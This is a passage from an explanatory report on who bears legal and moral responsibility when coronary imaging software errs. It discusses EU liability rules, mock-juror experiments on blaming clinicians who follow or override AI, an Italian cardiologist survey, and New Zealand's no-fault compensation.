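Article 14 will not settle who pays when a patient is harmed. It might make an operator's defence harder, because a patient's lawyer could argue that someone trained to recognize automation bias had less excuse for it. But it could help the operator if the company had designed the screen so that errors were hard to see.

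Claims against manufacturers come under different rules. A revised EU product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by defective software will have to prove that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if the claim is likely to be true but too technically complex for the patient to prove.

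### How mock jurors assign blame

Court decisions offer little guidance on liability. Mello and Guha reviewed American decisions for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) and found so few about AI that they drew mainly on cases involving older software. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which a patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected the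 advice and gave standard care gained no similar benefit.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, 73% when AI had found the bleed, and 50% when AI had missed it too. The figures for lung cancer, in the same order, were 65%, 79% and 64%.

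Participants thus blamed a clinician considerably more for disagreeing with a correct AI result, but making the same mistake as the AI gave the clinician little protection. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. Only about 49% then did so in the case of the brain bleed that the AI had found, though the information made less difference in the lung cancer case.

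These experiments suggest that an operator who overrode the software's correct stent size would fare worse with a jury than one who made the same mistake without software. They are less informative about an operator who followed an incorrect size, because Bernstein and colleagues' AI made no false alarms in the cases that participants judged. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and coronary stenting involves choosing a device during a procedure as well as making a diagnosis.

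### Deference and defensive overriding

If operators expect juries to react this way, accepting the reading is often safer for them. A reading that overstates a stenosis might lead to an unnecessary stent, but the artery would look good afterwards and the mistake might go unnoticed. An operator who rejects a correct reading leaves evidence of the disagreement. Fear of liability could therefore add to automation bias even in operators who don't especially trust the software.

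The clearance wording can push operators the other way. An operator who fears being accused of blindly following a machine may change an outline slightly to show independent judgment, or order a pressure-wire test for a reading far from any cutoff, mainly to have a second number on file. An operator could also leave the software off so that no reading can later contradict the decision. This would protect the operator, but patients whom the software could have helped would go without it.

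These are predictions from the rules and the jury experiments, not observations of operators at work. A hospital could weaken both incentives by running the kind of audit described earlier and recording the software's error rate in its own patients. The brain bleed results suggest that jurors may judge an override less harshly if they know how often the software is wrong.

### What Italian cardiologists said in July 2026

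Some coronary operators already worry that liability is unclear. *A Survey on Perspectives Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Italian Interventional Cardiologists* (Biondi-Zoccai, Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues, 2026) received 129 completed questionnaires from 5,636 invitations, a response rate of 2.3%. Some addresses came from databases of medical publications, so some invitees may not have been eligible. The response rate among eligible cardiologists could be higher, but was probably still very low.

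| Response | Number | Share of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may encourage excessive reliance on its recommendations | 80 | 62.0% |
| Physicians must be able to confirm, modify or disregard its advice | 76 | 58.9% |
| Uncertainty about legal responsibility for errors is a barrier | 58 | 45.0% |
| A clear legal framework is needed for adoption | 57 | 44.2% |

Legal uncertainty was the most common barrier, ahead of poor integration with hospital systems (34.9%). Laboratory directors and department heads named legal uncertainty more often (53.7%) than staff cardiologists did (38.0%), but the difference could be due to chance. About half of respondents reported good or high trust in AI, and 86.8% were quite or very interested in using it in future.

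Biondi-Zoccai and colleagues caution that the sample may not represent Italian operators. People with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer, and the percentages don't show which way this shifted the results. Most respondents also had no experience of the software discussed here. 20.2% used AI for imaging inside the arteries and 13.2% for assessing whether a narrowing limits flow. The 62.0% who expected over-reliance saw it as a general risk, but the survey did not measure whether they over-relied on AI themselves.

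### Whether the physician should carry the final responsibility

The Italian respondents wanted to keep control over decisions, and the usual view is that responsibility comes with it. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) defend this view on moral grounds, arguing that software can't be responsible for a patient because it doesn't understand right and wrong and can't respond to suffering. An accurate prediction also doesn't settle how a particular patient should be treated. For example, a correct reading of 75% stenosis doesn't tell the operator whether a frail patient with few symptoms would benefit from a stent.

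Omeljančiuk and colleagues consider it a professional failure to refuse to use a tool without good reason if evidence shows that it reduces errors. They also want hospitals to preserve clinicians' authority to override the tool, and its outputs to be traceable and explainable. But they concede that responsibility becomes unclear when clinicians depend on software they can't verify.

Holm and colleagues start from that problem and imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital tells her to use an AI system that is better than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% probability of one diagnosis, which fits the patient's symptoms, and recommends a treatment. The patient has a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous. Under standard principles, the doctor may be negligent if a specialist would have decided correctly, even though the hospital put her under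 time pressure and told her to trust the system. Holm and colleagues accept that following obviously flawed advice can be negligent, but argue that over-reliance is predictable and usually not negligent.

A coronary operator is better able than this doctor to check the software, because the operator is a specialist who can see the outline behind the number and can often measure again. This supports holding operators responsible for errors that are obvious on the screen, provided they had time to look, but not blaming them equally for a wrong scale or for diffuse disease that the angiogram doesn't show. The experiments described earlier also give little reason to assume that specialists will catch every error. Manufacturers are better placed to prevent faults that recur across many hospitals, because one operator may see a particular fault only once.

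Making manufacturers pay for more of these injuries would give them a reason to fix such faults, but the patient might still face a long dispute over whether the software, the hospital or the operator caused the harm. No-fault compensation avoids that dispute. In New Zealand, patients can't sue for damages over a treatment injury but can claim from a public scheme funded by levies on earners and by taxes. They have to show that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment, taking their health into account. Between 1992 and 2005 they also had to show medical error.

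Under such a scheme, the patient with the torn artery would have the same claim whether the operator had followed a wrong reading or overridden a correct one. A patient whose stented artery gradually narrowed again might find it harder to claim, because that can happen after good treatment. The scheme would have to distinguish injuries from ordinary complications.

Holm and colleagues acknowledge that no-fault schemes can cost more because more patients qualify, and New Zealand's costs rose after its reforms. Critics also argue that removing blame weakens the incentive to avoid mistakes. With coronary software, that incentive would have to come from elsewhere, such as professional discipline for careless operators and regulators who require manufacturers to correct recurring errors. No-fault compensation should make clinicians more willing to report those errors, since a report would no longer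 help a patient sue them.
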